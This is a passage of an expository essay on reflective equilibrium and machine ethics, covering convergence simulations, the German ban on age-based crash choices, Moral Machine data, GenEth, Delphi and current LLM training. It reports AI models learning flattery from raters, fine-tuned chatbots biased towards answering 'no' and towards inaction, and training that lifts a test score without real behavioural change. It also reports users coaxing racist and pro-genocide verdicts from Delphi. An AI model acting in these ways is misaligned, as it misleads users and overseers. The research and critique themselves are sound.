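Another old objection is that people who start from different judgements will end up with different but equally coherent equilibria. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, tested this with the model that Beisbart and colleagues built. He generated 13,000 random networks of seven sentences and their negations, and ran the process from two random starting points in each. He looked at full equilibria, which have the highest possible score and a theory that implies all of the commitments and nothing else. In 2,444 networks,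 each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these (27%) both led to the same one.

That rate is low, but Freivogel also measured something less demanding, whether two people could combine their views without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Some of that gain comes from people sorting out their own views rather than moving closer together, because starting views that contradict themselves count as incompatible with everything.

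For 30 of the networks, Freivogel tried every possible starting point. Typically, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, and they reached only 22 different equilibria. So the method rules out most positions. But it didn't settle any question for everybody, because for every sentence in every network, at least one equilibrium included the sentence and at least one included its negation.

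Agreement should be easier to reach in practice because real people's starting points vary less than random ones, though the much larger size of real topics, compared with seven sentences, should make it harder. Freivogel mentions that one careful application of the method, to the principle of taking precautions against uncertain dangers, involved more than a hundred sentences.

People can also start from the same place and reach different results. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated groups of ten agents who meet cases one at a time. Each agent's principle consists of a typical case and a limit on how much another case can differ from it and still fall under the principle. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, an agent can suppress the intuition, change the typical case, change the limit, or set the case aside for later.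 The method permits all four responses, so two agents can both apply it correctly and diverge at the first conflict.

Ten agents who began with different principles usually reached nearly ten different equilibria. Sharing a starting principle helped, but the agents still tended to drift apart, and more so when they had more intuitions, because each conflict was another chance to choose differently. They converged well only when they also considered the cases in the same order, agreed on which features mattered most and mostly resolved conflicts in the same way.

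This result should worry anyone who expects collecting more judgements to produce agreement. It may be too pessimistic, since the simulation usually assigned intuitions to cases at random, and human intuitions have more of a pattern. But when Baumgaertner and Lassiter gave the intuitions a pattern, it helped only if there were few intuitions. They suspect that people in real communities reach agreement largely by talking to one another, which the simulated agents couldn't do, and by following precedent, as judges do.

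Researchers could easily adopt the practice of precedent by recording how they settled each conflict and settling similar ones the same way unless they had a reason not to. The record would also help them apply Scanlon's reply to the objection that people can reach different equilibria. He recommends that people who disagree go back over their reasoning, find where they diverged, and ask who made the better decision at that point. Two research teams could do this by comparing their records, whereas philosophers have to rely on memory.

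### Language models

Several groups have applied these ideas to language models. Betz and Richardson (2022), for example, used a method inspired by reflective equilibrium to train a model on its own output, which reduced the contradictions among its beliefs.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain why making a model more coherent can make it more accurate, even without new correct answers to learn from. In their procedure, the model answers a set of questions, then answers one of them again with its answers to all the others in view. As it repeats this step, the answers gradually become easier to predict from one another. Qiu and colleagues prove that this search for coherence is a form of regularisation, which in statistics means penalising needless complexity when fitting a curve. The model's original training determines what counts as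 simple. Their guarantee of accuracy is strongest when that training closely matches the process that generates the correct answers.

It is disputed whether making moral judgements more coherent also makes them more accurate. A model's original training teaches it what people tend to write, so making its verdicts more coherent will probably move them towards whatever best fits the rest of human writing. This would help remove stray errors and contradictions, but it would do little about a prejudice that runs throughout the training data, because the prejudiced answers can already be predicted very well from one another.

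*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* discusses a more common technique, in which developers write a constitution, or list of principles, and train the model to criticise and rewrite its answers until they comply. Brophy thinks this resembles reflective equilibrium, except that the principles aren't revised when a good answer violates one. He would like them to be open to revision as well. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) likewise accepts reflective equilibrium as an analogy for training but warns against equating the two, since optimisation is directed at an objective that somebody has already specified.

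Developers can rewrite a constitution before they train the next model. Suppose its principles tell a model to favour healthier patients, but in one test the model recommends the less healthy patient. Developers would normally treat that answer as an error and train the model not to give it. Before they revise the principle instead, someone has to review the answer and decide that the model was right.

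## When experts and the public disagree

When a principle conflicts with a judgement, the reviewer has to settle the conflict by somebody's standard, and experts and the public often have different standards. Awad and colleagues mention such disputes over who should get COVID-19 vaccines and ventilators, but their main example is about driverless cars. In 2017 a German commission decided that a car must not choose its victim by age when it can't avoid killing somebody. A year later, a survey of millions of people found a strong preference for sparing the young.

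### The German rule

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had fourteen members, including lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. A former judge of Germany's constitutional court chaired it. Its ninth rule prohibits cars from distinguishing between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.

The commission's reason was human dignity. The constitutional court had held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, even by shooting down a hijacked plane, because this would treat them as mere instruments. The commission still thought that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries could be justified. Nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so a program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms. The commission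 compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people who can't be identified beforehand. Its members couldn't agree about emergencies in which several people are already in danger and the only question is how many to save.

This argument rules out choosing by sex, since a car that spares women raises the risk to men throughout their lives. Age is harder to judge because everyone is young before they are old. Suppose a rule that favours the young lowers a child's risk of death by one in a million and raises a pensioner's by the same amount. Somebody born after the rule takes effect gets the lower risk first and the higher one later, and would probably accept the exchange. Somebody who is already 75 gets only the higher risk. The rule fails the commission's test if we compare people's risks today, but it may pass if we compare their risks over whole lives.

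Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, defended the ban in the Technical University of Munich interview *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. The interviewer suggested that most drivers would hit an older person rather than a child. Lütge replied that a driver is a human being capable of moral choice, whereas programmers decide how a system will treat people in future situations. If he is right, even a perfect model of how good drivers judge such emergencies could be wrong for a car.

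The ban also appears in a government bill on driverless vehicles, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), which requires that their accident-avoidance systems not weigh human lives by personal characteristics. Germany's law on autonomous driving followed that July.

### What visitors to the Moral Machine chose

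The survey comes from the Moral Machine, the website that also supplied the public's trolley verdicts. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each of a session's thirteen dilemmas, the visitor chose which of two groups the car should save. Each group had one to five characters, such as babies, doctors, homeless people or dogs.

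Twelve of the dilemmas tested age, sex, fitness, social status, species and the number of lives, with two dilemmas for each feature. The site also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve, whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the researchers estimate the effect of each of the nine features separately.

Each effect is the difference between two probabilities. For age, the probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old. Visitors had to save one group or the other, so they saved the younger group about three times in four. Only the preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were comparably strong. Visitors also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly.

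The researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped them by their pattern of answers. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" group that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a "Southern" group of mostly Latin American countries. Participants in collectivist cultures, which place more emphasis on respect for older people, favoured the young less. Participants in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more (a correlation of 0.41).

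Differences between individuals mattered less. Nearly half a million visitors gave their age, sex, income, education, politics and religious views, and none of these traits divided them into groups with opposite preferences. Older visitors, for example, also tended to save the young.

### How the question changes the answer

Visitors to the Moral Machine site couldn't say that age should be ignored. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program self-driving cars, and let about half of them also choose to treat both groups equally. Among people who had to choose between men and women, 88% saved the women, but 98% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

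In their reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording. Two of the options mentioned killing, as in "Kill elderly people and save children", while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. Describing it as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately would have been just as accurate and much less attractive. Bigman and Gray had run a second study in which the third option did mention killing, and support for it was lower on several questions.

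Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, found a further problem. Ignoring age and sex is only a way of *not* choosing, so the car still needs a rule that determines whom it hits. They offered 102 people three such rules: stay on course, pick at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Support for impartiality depended a great deal on how the researchers described it, at least for age:

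| Impartial option | Chose it over favouring an age group | Chose it over favouring a sex |
|---|---|---|
| "Treat equally" (Bigman and Gray) | 77% | 98% |
| Decide whom to kill without considering the feature (Bigman and Gray) | 61% | 93% |
| Follow a specific rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 41% | 90% |

The samples differ, so the wording may not explain the whole decline. But the public's apparent conflict with the commission over sex seems to come almost entirely from the forced choice. The conflict over age doesn't seem to, since the other 59% of answers in the study by Paulo and colleagues favoured saving the young.

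After their thirteen decisions, 585,531 visitors to the Moral Machine also adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should matter, and could put a slider in the middle to treat both sides equally. Most still favoured the young. For social status, the most common answer was equality, although the same visitors' decisions had favoured people of high status. Each slider started near the preference the site had inferred from the visitor's decisions, which may have discouraged people from moving it to the middle. This makes the result for status more convincing and the result for age less so.

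### Expert limits and public tie-breaks

One way to settle the conflict is to let experts set limits that survey results cannot override, as the German commission did. This protects people whom a majority would sacrifice. In the Moral Machine data, for example, respondents were less likely to spare a lone criminal than a lone dog.

Limits set by experts can block the public's view even when the public is right and the experts are wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that hospital ethics committees often meet too briefly to hear every member, may listen to some members more than others, and can fall into groupthink. Experts in different fields also reach different conclusions. Most kidney exchanges already take age into account, they say, while the German commission wouldn't allow a car to do so. A young patient may get more years out of a kidney, but a child who survives a crash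 also has more years ahead than a pensioner, so anyone who accepts both policies needs another reason for treating the cases differently.

Public preferences could instead be used only to break ties, as they were in the kidney program that first maximised the number of transplants. With cars, this would give the public almost everything it wants on age. If only the number of lives counts, a choice between one child and one pensioner is a tie, so public preference would decide it and the car would spare the child. The commission's ban is meant for exactly such cases. Tie-breaking is a compromise only when both sides agree that the tied options are equally acceptable and that the public may choose between them on any grounds.

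### Informing the public and idealising its views

Awad and colleagues suggest that telling people more about dialysis might bring their views on allocating kidneys closer to those of experts. Drivers and pedestrians might also change their views if they knew more about self-driving cars. The Moral Machine showed visitors exactly who was in front of the car and who would die, but a real car can't be certain of either. Someone who learned that a car might mistake a short adult for a child could well prefer a rule that ignores age.

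Information won't change the mind of someone who simply thinks that a child has more to lose. Awad and colleagues also mention teaching the public which positions are normatively defensible, which is closer to persuasion. If experts choose the lessons and repeat them until the public agrees, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the experts are right. A fair exercise would also have to let the experts change their minds.

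Judging by the status sliders, a designer might be able to idealise public views without replacing them. Visitors favoured high-status characters in their decisions but mostly rejected that preference when asked directly, so a designer who removed it would be correcting them by their own standard. The same method would probably leave the preference for the young in place. If a designer went further and predicted what people would think if they were fully informed and unbiased, the public could no longer recognise the result as its own view. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that basing policy on such predictions would be controversial.

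### Letting models of people vote

A self-driving car could use models of what people would choose to decide what to do in a crash, when there is no time to poll them. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system with data from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine. It estimates how much weight each visitor gives to each feature of the options, averages those weights into a single model, and chooses the option the model scores highest.

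The result can differ from an ordinary majority vote. As with the kidney scores, the gap between two options reflects how reliably a person chooses between them. A gap of 0.25 means choosing the preferred option about 60% of the time, and a gap of 1 means choosing it about 84% of the time. Suppose 60 people lean towards the pensioner by 0.25 and 40 people favour the child by 1. The average is

(40 × 1 − 60 × 0.25) / 100 = 0.25

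in favour of the child, although most people prefer to save the pensioner. This may be reasonable if consistent answers reflect strong convictions. But someone who cares deeply and finds the choice agonising may also answer inconsistently, and would then have less influence.

Averaging takes everyone's answers into account and always produces a decision, but it doesn't check whether the preferences are acceptable. If the visitors favour high-status people, the car will too, unless the designers remove status from the model first, which would itself be a limit set by experts. The data also come from forced choices, so a person who wanted the car to ignore sex had no direct way to express that.

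### Collective reflective equilibrium

In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and Controversial Novel Technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose using surveys as one input to deliberation that aims to make public attitudes, people's behaviour and competing ethical principles fit together, much as an individual does in ordinary reflective equilibrium. They would give public attitudes more influence where reasonable people disagree about the ethics than where there is an ethical consensus.

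In the German case, this approach would treat the visitors' preferences differently from one another. Hardly any moral theory supports saving an executive over a homeless person, and most visitors rejected that preference themselves, so it should be discarded. Saving more lives has public support and a plausible ethical defence. People can reasonably disagree about age, because one can appeal to the equal worth of every person or to the years of life a child would lose. Public opinion should therefore have some influence on how age is treated, though the surveys don't yet show clearly what that opinion is.

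This seems the most sensible of the methods, since it explains why the public might prevail on age but not on status. It is less predictable than a fixed rule or a vote, though. Somebody also has to decide which disagreements are reasonable, and giving that job to a panel of ethicists again raises the question of whose standard should prevail.

### Rules that people reject

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues argue that ethicists could agree on a rule for driverless cars and their work would still be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to switch to the cars. Suppose driverless cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and that a choice between a child and an older person comes up ten times a year. If a ban on choosing by age led 5% of buyers to keep their old cars, and the benefit fell in proportion, about 50 more people would die each year. So even someone who firmly believed in the ban would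 have a reason to worry about how the public would react.

The researchers predict a strong backlash against the ban the first time a car sacrifices children. But when Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road, 90% chose the one that ignored personal characteristics. The other car considered sex and status as well as age, so some of them may have been objecting mainly to the sexism. Even so, the result suggests that people might tolerate a ban that isn't their first choice, and a policy only has to be acceptable to enough people.

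Popularity doesn't make a rule right. If living with inequality leads people to value the rich more, a car that follows their preferences will add to that inequality. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues themselves say that public preferences shouldn't necessarily be the main basis for policy.

One of the two arguments is about what is right and the other is about what people will accept, so designers should record the conclusions separately. If a hospital gives some weight to a popular preference only because donors might otherwise withdraw, it should record that reason. Later developers could then drop the preference when public opinion changes, instead of mistaking it for a moral judgement that the hospital endorsed.

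### Who is missing

The Moral Machine had respondents almost everywhere, but they chose to take part and needed an internet connection. The 130 countries compared had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each. If every respondent counted equally, the country with the most respondents would have more than 4,000 times the influence of the country with the fewest. Giving each country the same weight would instead let about a hundred internet users represent a whole population.

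The critics' samples were even narrower. Bigman and Gray surveyed only Americans and Britons, and Paulo and colleagues' participants had an average age of 37. Experts aren't representative either. Thirteen of the German commission's fourteen members were men, and Awad and colleagues admit that computational ethics is biased towards rich Western countries. Researchers can at least recruit the people a survey missed, but if they all share a blind spot, they may not think to ask about it.

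The people missing from surveys about age include many of those with the most to lose. Bigman and Gray wanted their first American sample to match the population, but recruited only 328 of the 467 people over 58 they needed. They could have counted each older person about 1.4 times, but this assumes that older people who answer online surveys think like those who don't. A hospital would face the same problem with a survey about kidneys. Elderly patients who spend several days a week on dialysis are among the least likely to fill it in, and a preference for the young would harm them the most.

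## Building corrections into a system

The way to correct a hospital's kidney program depends on how the program makes its choices. If it follows written rules, a developer can delete the line that penalises heavy drinkers. A language model has no such line, so developers have to train the correction in and then test whether it worked.

### Learning a principle from ethicists

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted machines to follow principles that ethicists accept. Ethicists often agree about a case without having stated the principle behind their verdict, so the Andersons had a computer search for the principle.

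The two researchers began with a medical question: when an adult patient refuses a recommended treatment, should a health worker accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind? Scoring both options on three duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good) gave 18 possible cases. The computer learned from four of them and found a rule that matched the ethicists' consensus on the other 14. Under this rule, the health worker should try again if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to harm or forgo a great deal of benefit. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had stated that rule before.

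Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, extended the method to any subject on which ethicists can supply cases. One of their examples is a car that can take control from its driver. Suppose two drivers are speeding. One is taking a passenger to hospital, and the other is far over the limit for no apparent reason. An ethicist scores each option by how well it satisfies the relevant duties:

| | Respect the driver's autonomy | Keep to the speed limit | Prevent imminent harm |
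|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital trip: take control | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Hospital trip: leave the driver alone | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Reckless speeding: take control | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Reckless speeding: leave the driver alone | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The ethicist judges that the car should leave the first driver alone and take control from the second. The program subtracts the scores of the worse option from those of the better one, which gives (2, −2, 2) for the hospital trip and (−2, 4, 0) for the reckless driver. It then searches for a rule that accepts these differences and rejects the same differences with their signs reversed, which represent the wrong choices. It starts with a rule so loose that it accepts everything, and raises the minimum scores until the rule rejects every wrong choice. If the rule then also rejects a right choice, the program adds another clause that accepts it.

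From six driving cases, it learned a rule with five clauses. An action is preferable if it satisfies any one of them, and two are enough for these drivers:

- *Harm clause*: the action is better at preventing imminent harm by at least 1.
- *Speed clause*: the action is better at keeping to the speed limit by at least 1, and worse at preventing imminent harm by no more than 1.

Leaving the hospital driver alone satisfies the harm clause. Taking control from that driver fails the speed clause because it loses 2 on harm. Taking control from the reckless driver easily satisfies the speed clause.

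The speed clause doesn't distinguish slight speeding from reckless driving. Suppose a driver is going slightly too fast, and the ethicist scores taking control 1 for the speed limit and leaving the driver alone −1. Taking control is then 2 better on speed and no worse on harm, so the car takes control under the rule. Ethicists who object can enter this as a new case. The program would have to raise the minimum in the speed clause from 1 to more than 2, which would still cover the reckless driver, and find a clause that leaves the slightly speeding driver in control. Anyone can then see which number changed and which case led to the change.

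The program also detects when two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts. If the ethicist stands by both verdicts, the cases must differ in a way the scores don't capture, so the ethicist has to name a new feature or use a finer scale. This makes the program a small working version of reflective equilibrium. Unlike Beisbart and colleagues' model, it can change its initial vocabulary, although a person has to supply the new terms.

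Anderson and Anderson tested their program's rules by asking five ethicists 28 questions about driving, search and rescue, medication reminders and refusals of treatment. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. But one was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the questions came from cases the program had learned from, so the test mostly shows that other ethicists accept the original verdicts.

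People make much of the moral judgement when they assign the scores. Somebody has to decide that stopping a driver on the way to hospital counts as −1 on preventing harm, and the program takes that number as given. The program also can't settle questions that divide ethicists. Anderson and Anderson think machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree, but a kidney program can't avoid them, because ignoring a patient's drinking is as much a decision as counting it.

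### Testing a plan against principles

Kim and colleagues take their principles from moral theory and use data only for the facts. They write each decision as an action plan, which lists an action and the reasons the agent believes justify it. They then use a principle to derive a "test proposition", a statement that must be true for the plan to be ethical. Data can help show whether it is true.

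Take an ambulance with this plan: if using the siren and lights would get us there sooner, use them. The first principle is that an agent must be able to believe, rationally, that everyone with the same reasons could act in the same way. In symbols, the plan passes only if

◇<sub>*a*</sub> *P*( ∀*x* (*C*(*x*) ⇒<sub>*x*</sub> *A*(*x*)) ∧ *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) ).

- *C*(*a*) means that the siren would get ambulance *a* there sooner, and *A*(*a*) means that *a* uses it.
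- The arrow ⇒<sub>*x*</sub> means that *x* takes the reason to justify the action, and ∀*x* means that this holds for everyone.
- *P* means "it is physically possible that", and ◇<sub>*a*</sub> means "*a* can rationally believe that".

So the driver has to be able to believe that every ambulance could use its siren on every trip, emergency or not, and that the siren would still save time. Researchers can investigate how motorists would react. If most motorists would start to ignore sirens, the proposition is false and the plan is unethical. A plan to use the siren only in emergencies would presumably pass.

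Like Kant's test, this one checks whether the plan would still work if universalised, whereas the universalisation in the fishing experiments concerns how badly things would go. Kim and colleagues also deal with the trick of universalising only to people named John. They require a plan to state the most general conditions that the agent takes as a justification, and being named John doesn't justify anything. It can be hard to tell what a person's real reasons are, but a rule-based machine's conditions are written in its code, where others can check them.

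A second principle requires the agent to choose, from the actions that pass the other tests, the one it can rationally believe will produce the most total welfare. People's opinions matter here because they help to predict what people will do. In some parts of the world, drivers join a busy road without waiting for a gap, and the traffic makes room because everyone expects it. Doing this elsewhere would surprise other drivers and might cause a crash, so a self-driving car should find out what local drivers consider acceptable. On this approach, a survey showing that the public disapproves of heavy drinkers would not in itself be a reason to put them lower on a kidney list. Evidence that donors would withdraw if the hospital ignored drinking could be a reason, because it would affect how many people get kidneys.

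The third principle, respect for autonomy, forbids plans that the agent can't rationally believe to be consistent with other people's ethical plans, unless those people have given informed consent. Suppose a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows close behind. Kim and colleagues conclude that the driver must brake, because failing to brake is plainly inconsistent with the pedestrian's plans. Braking might injure the person behind, but the driver can rationally believe that it won't.

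Most people would probably brake too, but the argument also requires braking in cases where it seems wrong. Kim and colleagues say that avoiding a rear-end collision only has to be possible, even if it is improbable, so the driver would have to brake even if a coach with fifty passengers were behind and would very probably crash. If the pedestrian had a slim chance of jumping clear, both options would pass the autonomy test and the choice would depend on total welfare. A tiny change in the odds can thus change which principle determines the choice. Replacing "possible" with a minimum probability would help, but somebody would have to choose that minimum, and moral theory doesn't supply one.

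Kim and colleagues accept that their method works only if the part of the machine that makes ethical decisions runs on rules. They don't think this is unrealistic, since an ordinary car already runs on more than 100,000 lines of code. Rules would also suit a kidney program, which makes one kind of decision. It is harder to see how anyone could write action plans in advance for an assistant that people can ask about anything.

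### Delphi's verdicts on everyday life

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put a system called Delphi online. Anyone could type in a short description of an act and get a moral verdict. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers built Delphi by training an existing language model on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Paid online workers, most of them educated white Americans, made the judgements. Many of the situations came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

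Delphi handled changes of context that earlier systems could not. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It matched the workers' verdicts on 92.8% of new examples, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model of the time. Part of that gap had little to do with morality, since GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included examples of the answers the researchers wanted.

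The public sent Delphi more than four million queries, many of them meant to trip it up. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that when somebody asked about spending money on Christmas presents for one's children, Delphi rated $15 as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocide verdicts from it. The institute added a disclaimer within days, and later made people accept terms and conditions before asking anything.

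A critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), appeared the following month, and *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) developed it further. Delphi's makers had described Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics. Talat and colleagues reply that a survey can report what a group disapproves of, but "It's wrong" is itself a moral judgement, so a system that produces such sentences is doing normative ethics whatever its makers intend.

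They are right about the wording, which is easy to fix. The same model could produce "Most of the workers we asked would call this wrong." But rewording doesn't help once another program acts on the verdict. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to pick the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, and there its predictions work as a standard.

Talat and colleagues also object to averaging people's moral judgements. In a well-known contest, many people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average came very close to the truth. Talat and colleagues deny that morality has a single checkable answer like that, and point out that most people in some parts of Europe are prejudiced against Roma. This example should trouble even someone who thinks moral questions do have right answers, because averaging doesn't remove an error that most people share.

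Some of the training data weren't about morality. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is sound medical advice but hardly a moral judgement. Nobody is accountable for a new verdict, either. The workers could have defended their own judgements, but Delphi recombines these into judgements that none of them made. Talat and colleagues conclude that such models are "unsafe at any accuracy", and would rather developers added specific safeguards, as carmakers added seat belts, than tried to automate moral judgement.

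Any hospital that lets such a system choose its patients can take responsibility for the choices. But a patient who loses out will want to contest the reasons, and can't do so if the system gives only a verdict.

### Correcting Delphi

In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe Delphi more modestly than before, as a system that predicts the moral judgements of participants in the United States. They also report what they did about its biases. They had preferred learning from examples partly because it let them keep their own values out of the system as far as possible. But to measure bias, they had to take the moral position that all people have all the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

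Combining 38 rights with 213 descriptions of people produced 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's output disagreed with 1.3% of them. The rate was 6% for groups described by wealth or class, including the poor and the homeless, and zero for groups described by gender or sexual orientation.

To bring the rate down, the researchers collected questions that Delphi had got wrong on the public website, many about race and other social justice issues, and paid workers to judge them. Delphi+, a version trained further on these judgements, disagreed with 0.7% of the statements. The researchers made the correction by choosing what to ask about, while the judgements still came from the crowd. This would work well if people's views were sound but missing from the data, and badly if those views were prejudiced.

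Rewording the statements reduced disagreement more than retraining did. When the statements said that people *should have* each right, the original Delphi disagreed with only 0.2% of them. "People from North Korea have the right to…" can be a claim about morality or about what North Korea allows, and the second claim may well be false. Some of the apparent prejudice may therefore have been confusion between moral and factual claims. Anyone who corrects a model should find out whether they are correcting prejudice or this kind of confusion.

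A more ambitious version, Delphi<sup>HYBRID</sup>, adds explicit rules. Take the query "performing genocide if it creates jobs". The system works in four steps:

1. It rewrites the query in several ways and splits it into parts, such as "performing genocide" and "creating jobs".
2. It gets Delphi's verdict on each version and each part, and adds verdicts from ten moral rules, such as "Do not kill", based on the work of the philosopher Bernard Gert.
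3. It marks which of these verdicts contradict one another.
4. It searches for the set of verdicts that best satisfies the logical constraints, and reads the final answer from that set.

Suppose Delphi labels the full query "okay" but labels two paraphrases of it "wrong", and the rule against killing also counts against the "okay" verdict. The system can remove every contradiction by rejecting that verdict, whereas keeping it would mean rejecting three others. This process is again close to reflective equilibrium, and people can see which verdict the system rejected and what it conflicted with.

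The rules don't always determine the verdict. In another example, about shooting a bear to save a child, the rule against killing counts against shooting the bear, but the final verdict is neutral. That flexibility is necessary, but it means that writing down a rule doesn't guarantee that the system will follow it. The system also relies on other language models to paraphrase the query and draw out what it implies. If they miss that an act involves killing, the rule isn't applied.

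### How developers correct language models now

Developers of general-purpose assistants now follow much the same order on a far larger scale. They first train a model to predict human writing. Then they ask people which of two answers is better and train a second model to predict these choices, usually with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that turned comparisons of kidney patients into scores. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers score well on the second.

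The ratings correct the model in one sense, because people rate an answer more carefully than they write a comment online. But they are still human judgements, and an assistant trained only on them will learn whatever the raters like, including flattery. Written principles let developers ask for behaviour the raters wouldn't have chosen.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is a good example, because it both relies on human ethics and departs from it. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh many considerations quickly and sensibly, as a wise person does, and cares more about this practical skill than about moral theorising. It also wants Claude to keep to norms that nearly everyone shares, such as those against murder and torture and in favour of fairness and keeping commitments. If the conclusion of a clever argument seriously conflicts with these norms,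 Claude should take this as a sign that the argument has gone wrong. A drawback of this policy is that some arguments against common opinion, such as Singer's about the drowning child, may be right.

The clearest correction concerns honesty. Many people think it is fine to say they love a present they dislike, but Anthropic wants Claude not to tell even white lies. This is partly because Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust across all of them. For a model with millions of users, "What if everyone felt free to do that?" is close to a description of what will happen, rather than the thought experiment it is for a person. Such a strict standard is harder to defend in Parfit's Deadly Knowledge, where only a lie would save a woman's life. Claude could decline to answer, but that would not save her.

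Anthropic makes a different kind of correction by asking Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, even over its own ethical judgement. People don't usually ask this of a good person. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect and may have given Claude mistaken values without anyone noticing, so people need to be able to step in. A few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, work more like the rules in the older systems. The rest of its guidance mostly explains Anthropic's reasons, in the hope that a model which learns them will handle cases the rules don't cover.

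### Whether the corrections take hold

Some evidence supports that hope. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. A model trained to advise people facing ethical dilemmas almost completely stopped misbehaving in a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did training on stories in which AIs behave well. Training on cases that resembled the test raised the model's score on that test but made no difference in separate audits of its behaviour.

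This illustrates the difference between performance and competence. The results favour teaching reasons over drilling answers, but don't show that teaching reasons is always enough. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If a hospital trained a model not to hold drinking against kidney patients, it couldn't assume that the model would treat liver patients the same way.

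Training can also introduce errors that people don't make. Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and to 285 Americans (*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, 2025). When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people, which is an improvement by the standards of most moral theories. But when weighing costs and benefits conflicted with following a moral rule, the models had a stronger preference for doing nothing than the people did.

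Whether that preference is a mistake depends on one's moral theory, since many deontologists think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", which is harder to defend because rewording a question could reverse their advice. Such a model might answer "no" when a surgeon asks whether to operate, and "no" again when the surgeon asks whether to refrain. The human participants didn't have this bias. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

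Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared language models with and without the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this fine-tuning probably caused the biases. Developers may have rewarded caution so consistently that the models became biased towards the word "no", though the comparison doesn't establish this. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Still, the biases seem to have come from the stage of training that was supposed to improve on human text, so a hospital would have to compare its model's answers before and after each correction, and ask every question in two versions, with the meanings of "yes" and "no" swapped.

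## Testing whether the corrected system is morally competent

Suppose a hospital tests its corrected kidney program on 100 pairs of patients, and the public is wrong about ten of them. If programs are scored by how often they agree with the public, a program that gets every pair right scores 90%. A program that repeats the public's ten mistakes and makes ten more of its own also scores 90%, and one that copies the public on every pair scores 100%.

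A system that improves on human moral judgement will disagree with people in some cases, and a test of agreement will count those disagreements as errors. Kilov and colleagues compare this to arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer maths questions would not be considered good at maths, because it would reproduce their common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

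Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two tasks that tests often conflate. The first is to predict *P*(*j* | *q*, *π*), the probability that someone from a population *π* gives the judgement *j* on a question *q*. The second is to produce a judgement and a justification that validly derives it from a moral theory *T* and the relevant features of the case. A model can do either without the other. For example, it could argue validly from Singer's principle to the conclusion that people should give away most of their income, which would match hardly anybody's judgement. The second task is closer to what a corrected system has to do, but designers still have to choose a theory as the standard.

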